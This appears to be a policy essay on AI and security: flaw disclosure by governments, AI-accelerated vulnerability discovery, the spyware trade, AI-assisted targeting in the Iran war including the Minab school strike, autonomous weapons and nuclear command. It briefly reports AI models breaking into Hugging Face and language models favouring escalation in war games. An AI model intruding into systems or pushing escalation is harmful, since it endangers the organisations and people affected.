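OpenAI has a commercial interest in its $1bn pledge. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that the pledge consists of credits, access and training rather than cash, and that it came on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, a model whose hacking ability it rates as critical. A week later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, the company waived its licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, for governments at every level and halved their usage charges. Such discounts help public bodies with little money, but they also win OpenAI customers who may find it hard to leave when the price goes up.

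OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October as advice to lawmakers, calls on governments to require AI developers, the companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also asks governments to give defenders access to advanced AI, encourage investment in cybersecurity and strengthen public institutions. It wants them to tackle old problems too, including insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance and recovery.

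Some of these proposals would create demand for OpenAI's products. Others would cost it money, since it would have to meet the security requirements for developers, and its models had broken into Hugging Face three months earlier. The general diagnosis is sound despite this conflict of interest. Governments can guard against the conflict by requiring results, such as a patch within 14 days, and letting operators choose their tools. They could also pay subsidies as vouchers that utilities can spend with any approved supplier or on hiring an engineer.

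### Choosing between two ways to spend a budget

Suppose a hospital group has 10,000 computers. When a patch for a serious flaw comes out, the group currently updates 8,000 ordinary computers on day 30 and 2,000 old machines on day 180. It can afford one of two equally expensive projects. The first would speed up testing so that the ordinary computers get the patch on day 10. The second would permanently move 1,500 of the old machines to an isolated network.

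We can compare the projects using the number of exposed computers multiplied by the number of days each stays exposed. This assumes that all computers matter equally, that every day is equally dangerous and that isolation works perfectly.

| | Ordinary computers | Old machines | Total computer-days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8,000 × 30 = 240,000 | 2,000 × 180 = 360,000 | 600,000 |
| Faster patching | 8,000 × 10 = 80,000 | 2,000 × 180 = 360,000 | 440,000 |
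| Isolating old machines | 8,000 × 30 = 240,000 | 500 × 180 = 90,000 | 330,000 |

Isolation is the better choice, even though it covers far fewer computers. Faster patching would be better if isolation stopped less than about 59% of attacks on the isolated machines.

The assumption that every day is equally dangerous matters just as much. If a worm like WannaCry arrived on day 20, 2,000 computers would be exposed with faster patching and 8,500 with isolation. On day 60, roughly when WannaCry struck, the figures would be 2,000 and 500. On day 5, neither project would have patched any computers, and only isolation would have protected any. Before it chooses, the hospital group should therefore estimate how soon attackers will exploit the flaw that a new patch fixes. If AI reduces that time to a few days, patching on day 10 will be too late, and the group will need to isolate its old machines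 and patch its internet-facing computers within hours.

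## Deciding whether governments disclose or keep the flaws they find

A maker can patch a flaw only after learning about it. Intelligence agencies employ some of the best people at finding flaws, but often have a reason to keep them secret. Suppose an agency finds an unknown flaw in a popular phone. If it tells the maker, a patch can protect everyone who updates, but the agency will soon lose its use of the flaw because its targets can update too. If it keeps the flaw secret, it can read a terrorist's messages or prepare an attack on an enemy's network, but every other owner of the phone stays exposed.

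Other people may discover a flaw that an agency keeps secret, steal it, or learn about it when the agency uses it. WannaCry spread with an exploit that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years before a group called the Shadow Brokers obtained and published it. Microsoft had a patch ready beforehand, reportedly because the NSA had warned it about the theft. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, used four previously unknown Windows flaws to sabotage Iranian centrifuges. After security firms analysed Stuxnet in 2010, criminals copied its exploit for one of those flaws.

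### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose or keep the flaws it finds. "Equities" here means agencies' competing interests. The government published the rules in November 2017, and The Washington Times (2017) called them its first public explanation of how it decides. Dark Reading (2017) reported that demands for openness had grown after the Shadow Brokers leak.

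An agency that finds or obtains a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies then have five working days to declare an interest. If the agencies disagree about what to do, a review board that meets monthly decides. Its members come from the Departments of Defense, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Treasury, Energy and Commerce, the CIA, the White House budget office and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. The board votes if it can't reach consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.

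The board considers how many people use the software, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, what damage they could do and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value to spies, police and the military, and asks whether they could get the same result another way. It also considers relations with companies and allies. The charter presumes that disclosure is usually in the national interest, but it doesn't specify how much each factor should count, so two boards could follow it and reach opposite decisions.

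The board has options between full disclosure and silence. It can publish a workaround without describing the flaw, warn allied governments in secret, or limit how agencies use the flaw. If it keeps a flaw, it reviews the decision every year.

Flaws can bypass the board if agencies hold them under agreements with companies or foreign governments, or if they are involved in especially sensitive operations. The details are classified. Board members learn how many flaws each agency has exempted, but not necessarily what they are. A flaw can also stay out of the process when an agency pays for its use without buying the technical details. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside firm to unlock an iPhone used by an attacker in San Bernardino, California, and then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought those details.

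### How often someone else finds the same flaw

If nobody else would ever have found a flaw, disclosing it protects almost no one. The best-known estimate of how often others find the same flaw comes from RAND, a US think tank, which studied more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. RAND found that unknown flaws lasted 6.9 years on average and that outsiders found 5.7% of them per year, according to the Black Hat conference slides *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that if rediscovery is rare enough, a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose anything from the NSA's stock.

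RAND probably underestimated the danger that somebody else would find the same flaw. Ablon explains in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* that the rate counts only flaws that somebody else both found and disclosed. If Russian spies had found one and kept it secret, RAND would have counted it as undiscovered.

In a 2017 paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, Herr, Schneier and Morris found that 15–20% of the flaws in their data were discovered independently at least twice within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20% within 90 days. Using these rates and an estimate of the NSA's stock of flaws, they suggested that flaws the government kept could account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. But they studied flaws that people had reported for fixing, while RAND studied ones that a private group had chosen to exploit. Many people search popular products for flaws to report,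 so the Belfer rate may be too high for the obscure flaws an agency would want to keep.

If a share r of secret flaws is rediscovered each year, the chance that someone else has found a given flaw after t years is 1 − (1 − r)^t. The middle row uses the highest rate in the Harvard range, and the 50% in the last row is an assumption.

| Yearly rediscovery rate | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
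|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 1% | 6% | 11% | 25% |
| 20% | 5% | 20% | 36% | 67% |
| 50% | 16% | 50% | 75% | 97% |

Some flaws are harder to find than others, but the formula treats them all as equally hard. At a steady 5.7% a year, outsiders would have found 56% of RAND's flaws after 14 years, but CyberScoop reported that they had found only 40%. Outsiders find the easy flaws early, and the rest can stay secret for a long time.

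Nobody appears to have measured a yearly rate since AI systems started searching for flaws on a large scale, but an experiment on Windows gives some idea. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models twelve core components of Windows from December 2025, in compiled form and with no hints. They then checked each finding against the September 2026 version. Microsoft had repaired the exact defect in 48 of the 64 findings serious enough to let an attacker run code or gain extra privileges. An agency that had kept those 64 flaws since December would have lost three-quarters of them in nine months.

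That is faster than even the assumed 50% a year, but it isn't a rate for flaws in general. The same flaw counts more than once if several models found it, and the flaws a model can find are presumably the ones other people find soonest. The fixes may also have been in a few models' training data.

Of the 70 distinct flaws that still worked in September, only 16 had turned up in more than one model's search. This figure understates the overall overlap between models, because flaws that many people can find were the most likely to have been fixed already. When Kim and colleagues ran one model through the same targets eleven times with varying tools, each surviving flaw it found turned up in 2.6 runs on average. So the real rate of overlap depends heavily on how many people are searching and how often.

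The repeated scans in *HoF-Bench* support the same conclusion, although that test supplied the files that contained the flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery. A rate of 50% is therefore plausible for flaws that current models can find. RAND's figure may still be roughly right for flaws they can't find, until a better model comes out.

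### What faster rediscovery does to the case for keeping flaws

Suppose that an attacker who found a kept flaw would do $100 million of damage before anyone could patch it. Keeping it for a year costs the public $5.7 million on average at RAND's rate and $50 million at the assumed one. The intelligence it provides would have to be worth nearly nine times as much to justify the risk. (Both costs are too high if some of the people who rediscover flaws report them, because then the agency loses its tool and the public gains a patch.)

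An agency could instead conclude that it should keep more flaws. To have 10 usable ones left in two years, it needs about 11 today at RAND's rate but 40 at the assumed rate, and other people would find 30 of those 40. Short-lived flaws also give military commanders a reason to attack early, before somebody patches the flaw they depend on. That is dangerous in a crisis and a strong argument against letting agencies decide how many flaws they keep.

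Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argues that the US process for deciding whether to disclose flaws needs to change because AI will soon discover many more of them. Michael Daniel was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator and publicly defended an earlier version of the process.

Defenders of secrecy have two good replies. One is that agencies need some flaws for urgent operations. If an agency is using a flaw to follow a group that is planning an attack, reporting it this week could lead to deaths. But urgency justifies keeping a flaw secret for weeks or months rather than years. Even at the assumed rate, the chance that someone else finds the flaw within three months is only 16%.

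One argument for letting agencies keep some flaws is that disclosing a flaw in software only a rival uses, such as the control system of a foreign missile battery, would protect nobody at home. This exception is narrow, though, because most governments and armies run many of the same operating systems, phones and network equipment as everyone else.

Agencies can also break into systems without secret flaws, by using stolen passwords or known flaws that a target has not patched. Losing one secret flaw may therefore hurt an agency less than it claims, although known flaws are least likely to work against well-defended targets.

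### When the agency that hacks also tests the models

The NSA breaks into foreign systems, runs the secretariat that handles the flaws the government finds, and has a seat on the board that decides what to do with them. Since June, its director has also decided which AI models are capable enough for early government access. The agency also advises on the Gold Eagle clearinghouse.

There are good reasons to involve it, since few other agencies can judge what a model can do and the government needs to test its own systems. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that tests of Mythos exposed flaws in secret American systems, which officials could then fix. The newsletter Resilient Cyber also relayed reports that the NSA was using the model while the Pentagon still labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

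An agency with up to 30 days of early access could search the world's software for flaws before any of the software's makers had the same tool. If it kept those flaws secret, a policy meant to give defenders a head start would help the government's hackers instead. The testing framework is secret, so outsiders can't check what happens to the flaws. Nobody has shown that the NSA has misused its access, but even the suspicion could discourage companies from joining Gold Eagle. The legal guide *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists confidentiality among the questions companies should consider before taking part.

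The government could deal with much of this by requiring that any flaw found during pre-release testing, or sent to the clearinghouse, go straight to the maker of the affected product without a review of whether to keep it secret. The NSA would lose little, because once the model is public, the agency can search for flaws with the same tool as everybody else and put what it finds through the normal review. An agency that doesn't conduct foreign hacking, such as CISA, could hold the clearinghouse's reports of unpatched flaws.

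### China's two-day rule

Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report a flaw to its industry ministry within two days of learning about it. The rule generally bans people from publishing a flaw before a patch exists and from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. Later that year, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, whose engineer had found a very serious flaw in Log4j, which is widely used open-source software. The company had told Log4j's maintainers but not promptly told the ministry.

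The American process covers flaws that the government finds or buys, while the Chinese rule covers flaws that companies learn about, usually before they have fixed them. If a maker needs 30 days to write a patch, the state could use the flaw for up to 28 days. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traced how these reports could reach China's Ministry of State Security, which conducts foreign espionage. Microsoft said in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to Chinese groups' increased use of zero-days. Neither finding proves that the state exploited any particular reported flaw, and the ministry can also use the reports to warn Chinese companies.

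China may already have any flaw that the United States finds in software covered by the Chinese rule. Keeping such a flaw secret leaves Americans exposed to China, while patching it stops both sides from using it. For this software, American officials are therefore wrong when they argue, as they sometimes do, that disclosing flaws while China collects them amounts to unilateral disarmament. A better response to the rule is to help software makers fix flaws faster, which gives the Chinese state less time to exploit them.

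### The market in hacking tools

Governments that can't find flaws can buy them, or buy spyware that exploits them. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that, according to British intelligence, about 100 countries have bought such products. Police use them against organised crime, and some governments have used them against journalists and political opponents.

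Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to restrain this trade. Twenty-seven countries have signed its code of practice for states (Pall Mall Process, 2025). They commit to overseeing their own use of hacking tools, considering human rights when they license exports, and exploring ways to exclude irresponsible sellers from government contracts. Under the code, they should also define a process for deciding what to do with the flaws they discover, but the code has no provision for favouring disclosure or for showing the results to anyone outside government. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains how the signatories can apply the commitment on exports.

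On 11 November 2026, fourteen governments, including the United States, endorsed a second set of guidelines, this time for companies. Under these guidelines, sellers and investors should vet customers, build in technical safeguards, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). Firms are asked only to "consider" remedies for victims, and they face no penalty for ignoring the guidelines. About two-thirds of the 43 countries represented at the conference did not endorse them.

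*Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) quotes campaigners who wanted compulsory kill switches and binding conditions on public contracts. There is also no clear way to track what each country has done. *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (Cybersecurity Tech Accord, 2026), from a coalition of technology companies, cites a Ukrainian study that found little evidence that the code's signatories had changed their behaviour. Israel and India, home to several sellers, had not joined by July. Panagiotopoulos also notes that the process doesn't cover tools that governments build themselves, and an article in Lawfare calls for it to cover them.

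That gap will matter more as AI makes flaws cheaper to find. A government that once needed a broker may soon be able to find them by running a model on its own computers, which export licences and customer checks would not cover. For now, the signatories have the most influence as buyers. They could refuse to buy from firms that supply abusive governments, and refuse any contract that prevents them from reporting a flaw to the product's maker. Some sellers would refuse these terms or charge more, because a reported flaw can't be sold again. But unless contracts allow reporting, an agency can avoid its own government's review by buying flaws it is forbidden to disclose.

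### Rules for keeping a flaw

The American charter already favours disclosure in principle. A stronger default would require an agency to name the operation that needs the flaw and explain why nothing else would do, rather than cite a possible future use. Agencies would rightly object that they need tools ready before a crisis, but RAND found that the exploits it studied took a median of only 22 days to develop.

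A deadline on permission to keep a flaw would be the most useful change. If the board kept 20 flaws and the yearly rediscovery rate were 50%, other people would find about 10 of them by the first yearly review but only about three within 90 days. Permission could reasonably expire after 90 days unless the board voted to renew it, with a longer period for software that only a rival uses. To keep renewal from becoming automatic, the agency should have to show what it gained from the flaw in the previous 90 days and search for it again with the newest public model. If that model finds the flaw, the agency should assume that others will too.

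Published totals would let outsiders see whether the board follows its own presumption. The government has said that it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten that the board had previously decided to keep, but it didn't say how many it still held. The NSA's earlier claim that it disclosed 91% of the flaws it found was also hard to interpret, because the agency could have used the flaws before disclosing them, and the other 9% could have been the most dangerous. A yearly count of flaws submitted, disclosed, kept and exempted, with the median time kept, would reveal nothing about any operation. The government should also publish how many kept flaws somebody else later found. That would replace the 2017 estimates with a current rediscovery rate for the kind of flaws that agencies keep.

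Somebody independent has to read the files, because totals can't show whether individual decisions were sensible. A bill in Congress in 2017 would have written the process into law and made the Department of Homeland Security its chair, but it didn't pass, so a later administration can still rewrite the charter. In Britain, GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, runs its own process, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees it. An American reviewer would need security clearance, technical staff and access to the exempted flaws, since an agency that wanted to hide a flaw would exempt it. The reviewer should be able to send a flaw back to the board and report to Congress when an agency misses a deadline, but shouldn't have to approve each decision beforehand, because that could delay an urgent operation.

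## Limiting AI in weapons and military targeting

Armed forces use AI to recommend targets, with a person deciding whether to strike, and to guide autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets themselves once somebody has switched them on. They also use AI to support nuclear command. It can help to detect an attack, assess it or pass on orders, and a mistake could start a nuclear war.

| Use | Main danger | Limits available now | Position in early December 2026 |
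|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending targets | Staff approve wrong targets because they trust the system or have little time | Fresh evidence for each target, records of each decision, specialists in civilian harm | The US changed its procedures after a disaster but hasn't published its investigation |
| Weapons that choose targets | The weapon attacks the wrong thing and nobody can stop it | Limits on targets, places and duration; testing; legal review | UN talks ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty |
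| Nuclear command | A false warning or a rushed decision | Human control of the launch decision and of the warnings behind it | Political statements that nobody can verify |

### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days (The Washington Institute, *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*). The forces relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports and recommends targets. Anthropic's model Claude helped Maven analyse this material. Maven also helped staff choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). By September more than 100,000 personnel were using it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

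Some of AI's military benefits are protective. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Limits on AI targeting need not affect this use.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Twenty reviewers on duty around the clock could have spent about 29 minutes on each target. But staff can prepare strikes on buildings months before a war, so the pace of the first day doesn't by itself explain a failure to check those targets.

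### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and some early reports put the toll at 175 or more.

The building was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off from the base, lost its watchtowers, and gained three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it as military. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an American analyst had flagged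 the change in 2019, but the note never reached the people planning the strike because their systems weren't connected.

The extent of AI's role is disputed. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven's recommended targets for the first day included the site, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarises that investigation, notes that Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed a common human error. Semafor's sources for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed.

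These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People failed to update the label, and if Bloomberg is right, Maven then put the outdated label on a list that staff trusted. Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether staff would have caught the mistake without Maven.

Claude's part is even less clear. The New York Times reported that Claude helps to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike.

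The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November. Lawmakers say an investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require.

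### What a review rule could have caught

Merely requiring a human to approve each strike would probably not have saved the school, because an approver who saw only the military label had little reason to doubt it. People also tend to defer to machines. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Its combat system had labelled the airliner a fighter jet, and the crew believed the label despite contradictory data.

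A useful rule would require the reviewer to check evidence from outside the database that produced the target. For a building, the reviewer could compare a recent satellite image with the one used to identify it, search public sources, and look for unresolved notes from other analysts. Each of these checks could have exposed the error at Minab, where the walls and entrances had changed, the school had a website, and an analyst had already warned of a problem.

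Twenty analysts spending half an hour on each of 1,000 buildings would finish checking them in about three working days. If five of the buildings were wrongly labelled, and the check flagged four of them along with 5% of the rest, commanders would have to set aside 54 targets for a closer look and could strike the other 946. Setting those 54 aside would be a small military sacrifice to avoid four disasters, though the check would still miss one wrongly labelled building.

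The rule would need an exception for missile launchers and other mobile targets, because they could escape during an hour's delay. For these targets, a commander could require a live image and a second person's confirmation, and forbid strikes near schools and hospitals on old intelligence alone.

Central Command has since adopted some of this. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a Bloomberg report from September, describes dozens of changes that let Maven reassess intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff must also review planned targets more thoroughly. But Maven still can't correct the military's official databases, so its warnings help only if someone is required to resolve them before a strike.

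Checking targets also requires staff. Under a 2022 plan, the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut most of that work. An official told NPR that Central Command had one person assigned to it by the time of the war (Michigan Public, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said no such specialist had assessed the school.

### Whether AI makes strikes more accurate

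Supporters of AI targeting argue that it can reduce mistakes by noticing things that tired people miss. This is plausible. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. But the available evidence doesn't show that Maven has reduced such mistakes. In 2024 data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, though newer models may do better.

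The longest record comes from Somalia, where the US introduced an early version of Maven in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before and after, using counts by the monitoring group Airwars. Alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79 (Bot Mutiny, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data*, 2026).

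Most of that increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, which could explain both changes. The figures therefore can't show that Maven caused the additional deaths, but they also don't support the claim that it prevented civilian deaths.

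Better records would help to settle the question, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. For every strike, the military could record the data the system used, its recommendation, any warning it gave, who approved the strike and how long they spent on it. An inspector outside the chain of command could hold a copy. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm quoted by O'Connor, says the biggest risk is that nobody checks afterwards whether a decision was right.

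*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) proposes a pause, an independent audit and a public account after any strike that causes grave civilian harm. A pause that switched Maven off during a war could send staff back to slower methods that use the same outdated labels. A narrower pause would work better. After Minab, for example, commanders could have suspended strikes on buildings whose labels nobody had checked recently, while continuing to use Maven for other work.

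### Anthropic's contract limits

A supplier can refuse to let an army use its model for certain purposes. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 tested how well this works. Anthropic wanted to prohibit the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, the day before the war began, Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. The export controls imposed on Anthropic in June were a separate matter.

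Crootof takes Anthropic's position on weapons as a warning about reliability. Contractors have an incentive to exaggerate what their products can do, so an army should listen when a contractor admits its product isn't fit for a particular use. The Pentagon's best reply is that an elected government, not a company, should decide how a country fights. A company could also change its terms whenever it had new management or its finances shifted.

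Both points are reasonable, but the limits would have done little to protect the children in Minab even if the Pentagon had accepted them, because they covered weapons that fire without human approval and Maven recommends targets to people. Amodei's uncertainty about Claude's role also suggests that a supplier may not know whether a military customer is keeping to the terms.

The Pentagon can also change suppliers. Within hours of Hegseth's decision, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government said in a court case in June that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, had helped enable strikes on Iran. One company's refusal is therefore useful mainly as a public warning, while a limit written into law would apply to every supplier.

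Contracts could do more to protect civilians if militaries set the terms. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. A defence ministry could refuse to pay for a targeting system unless it shows how old its evidence is, keeps records and passes independent tests.

### Weapons that select their own targets

Autonomous weapons already exist. Some ships carry guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and some drones can finish an attack after jamming has cut their link to the pilot. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't adequately predict. It would restrict other autonomous weapons by limiting their types of target and the area, duration and number of attacks, and by requiring that a person be able to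 intervene.

Limits on how long or where a weapon can operate are easier to test than a general demand for "human control". An inspector can check whether a weapon shuts down after 30 minutes or outside a marked area. The Pentagon's 2023 directive is less specific, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment". Senior officials must also review a new autonomous weapon before development and again before use, though some supervised weapons that defend bases and ships are exempt.

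A 1977 treaty also requires most states to check whether a new weapon can comply with the laws of war. The United States has not joined it but conducts similar reviews. For AI weapons, these reviews should include attempts to fool the weapon. Crootof describes a test in which eight US Marines evaded a system trained to recognise them, some by somersaulting, some by hiding under a cardboard box and one by pretending to be a fir tree.

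Convincing tests also need many trials. To be 95% confident that a weapon mistakes fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one, testers need about 3,000 realistic trials with no such mistakes. They may have to start again after a software update.

In November 2026, states tried to agree on common rules at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. More than 100 states wanted new law, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pushed for a binding treaty negotiated within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). But all 128 parties have to agree, and Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November the conference settled for promising to "elaborate,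 by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remains open. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the failure to Russian and American opposition.

| Agreement | Support | Main content | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 states, not China or Russia | Legal reviews, testing, training and a way to switch systems off | No |
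| Seoul Blueprint for Action, 2024 | About 60 states, including the US but not China | Human responsibility and human control of nuclear weapons | No |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | 35 of 85 states attending, not the US or China | Human responsibility, clear chains of command and testing | No |
| Geneva mandate, November 2026 | 128 parties | More talks on an instrument | Undecided |

The states that want a treaty could now negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. They could finish faster without Russia, but the treaty wouldn't bind Russia or any other country that stayed out. The existing declarations can help willing armies compare their testing and reviews, but signing one is easy, so a signature is little evidence of how a country will behave.

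### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments don't appear to have published a more detailed version since. Their statement includes no means of verification and doesn't cover the systems that warn of an attack.

Early-warning systems matter because a person who controls the launch may still act on a false warning. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches.

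Because attacks are rare, even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms. A system that checks for an attack every minute and is wrong once in a million checks will raise a false alarm about every two years. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 per year, only about one alarm in 500 will be genuine. An officer who trusted an alarm because the system's checks are almost always correct would be making a serious mistake.

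Britain, France and the United States made a broader promise in 2022 to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" would cover warnings of an attack. China and the United States could adopt this wording and add that neither will treat an AI system's assessment as sufficient evidence of one. Each could also require confirmation from a second type of sensor that doesn't use the same software.

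Such a promise would be hard to verify, because no state will open its nuclear command systems to a rival. But each state has a strong reason to keep it, since a false alarm could destroy that state too. This makes nuclear command the most promising area for agreement between rivals, even without inspections.

### Would rivals ignore the limits?

The usual argument against limits is that Russia, China or Iran would ignore them and fight faster. Experience with the landmine treaty partly supports this argument. Russia never joined, and its invasion of Ukraine made Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states feel so threatened that they decided to leave. States are unlikely to keep a limit that they think could make them lose a war.

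The argument is much weaker when applied to limits that sacrifice little military advantage. American forces did not lack speed in Iran. By July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that he had mostly run out of targets, and the war was still going on in late November. Spending three days checking targets before the first strikes would hardly have changed that. Striking a wrong target also wastes a missile, and Crootof cites evidence from special operations in Afghanistan that missions succeeded more often as civilian harm fell.

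Limits can also make escalation less likely. If two autonomous fleets meet and each is programmed to fire at the first sign of attack, a sensor error could start a battle before either government knows. Crootof adds that language models used in war games have tended to favour escalation. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships. Rival states could agree on similar rules for uncrewed vessels and aircraft, such as minimum distances, and each could observe from outside whether the other complies.

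A country has good reason to check its targets and keep people in control of its nuclear weapons whatever its rivals do. The case for banning all autonomous drones depends more on what rivals do, because jamming can make remotely controlled drones useless. Ukraine would take a serious risk by giving up autonomous drones while Russia kept them. It would give up less by accepting limits on where these drones can operate and what they can attack.

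### Favouring defensive weapons

Drone interceptors seem to offer a way to favour defence. Ukraine's cheapest interceptors cost a few thousand dollars each, while the long-range Russian drones they pursue cost tens of thousands. If a $3,000 interceptor hits half the time, destroying a $35,000 drone costs $6,000 on average. A Patriot missile, which many armies would otherwise have to use, costs about $4 million.

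The motor, camera and chip that guide an interceptor towards a drone can also guide a bomb towards a truck once a buyer changes the software. Export controls on these cheap commercial parts would therefore be hard to limit to offensive uses, and could keep the parts from the countries that most need protection.

Governments can favour the parts of an air defence that are harder to use for attack. Microphones that listen for approaching drones reveal little about targets on the ground, and a gun fixed to a hospital roof can't strike a distant city. Manufacturers could also lock an interceptor's software so that it attacks only fast objects in the air, though a determined army could probably remove the lock. Funders could set conditions on how recipients use interceptors, and enforce them by controlling spare parts and updates.

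Even defensive weapons need limits. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet in Iraq, killing three airmen. A good defence may also make a government more willing to attack, since it has less retaliation to fear. Interceptors that protect a city from nightly drone attacks are still worth funding, but a donor should consider whether the recipient is likely to start a war once it has that protection.

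## Reducing the risk that AI helps make biological weapons

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or toxins to cause disease, and a contagious one could kill people far from where an attacker released it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans them but has no inspectors. Governments now fear that AI will enable small groups and individuals to make such weapons.

### Where AI could help and what stays hard

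A general model such as Claude or ChatGPT could advise an attacker, explain why an experiment failed or help plan a long project. Specialised models trained on genetic or protein data can also design new biological sequences. Researchers at the Arc Institute, a nonprofit laboratory in California, used one, Evo 2, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* (Igiogbe, 2026) reports that the researchers built the most promising designs and saw new viruses multiply. Their template was a virus that can't infect humans, so the result doesn't show that AI can design a human pathogen.

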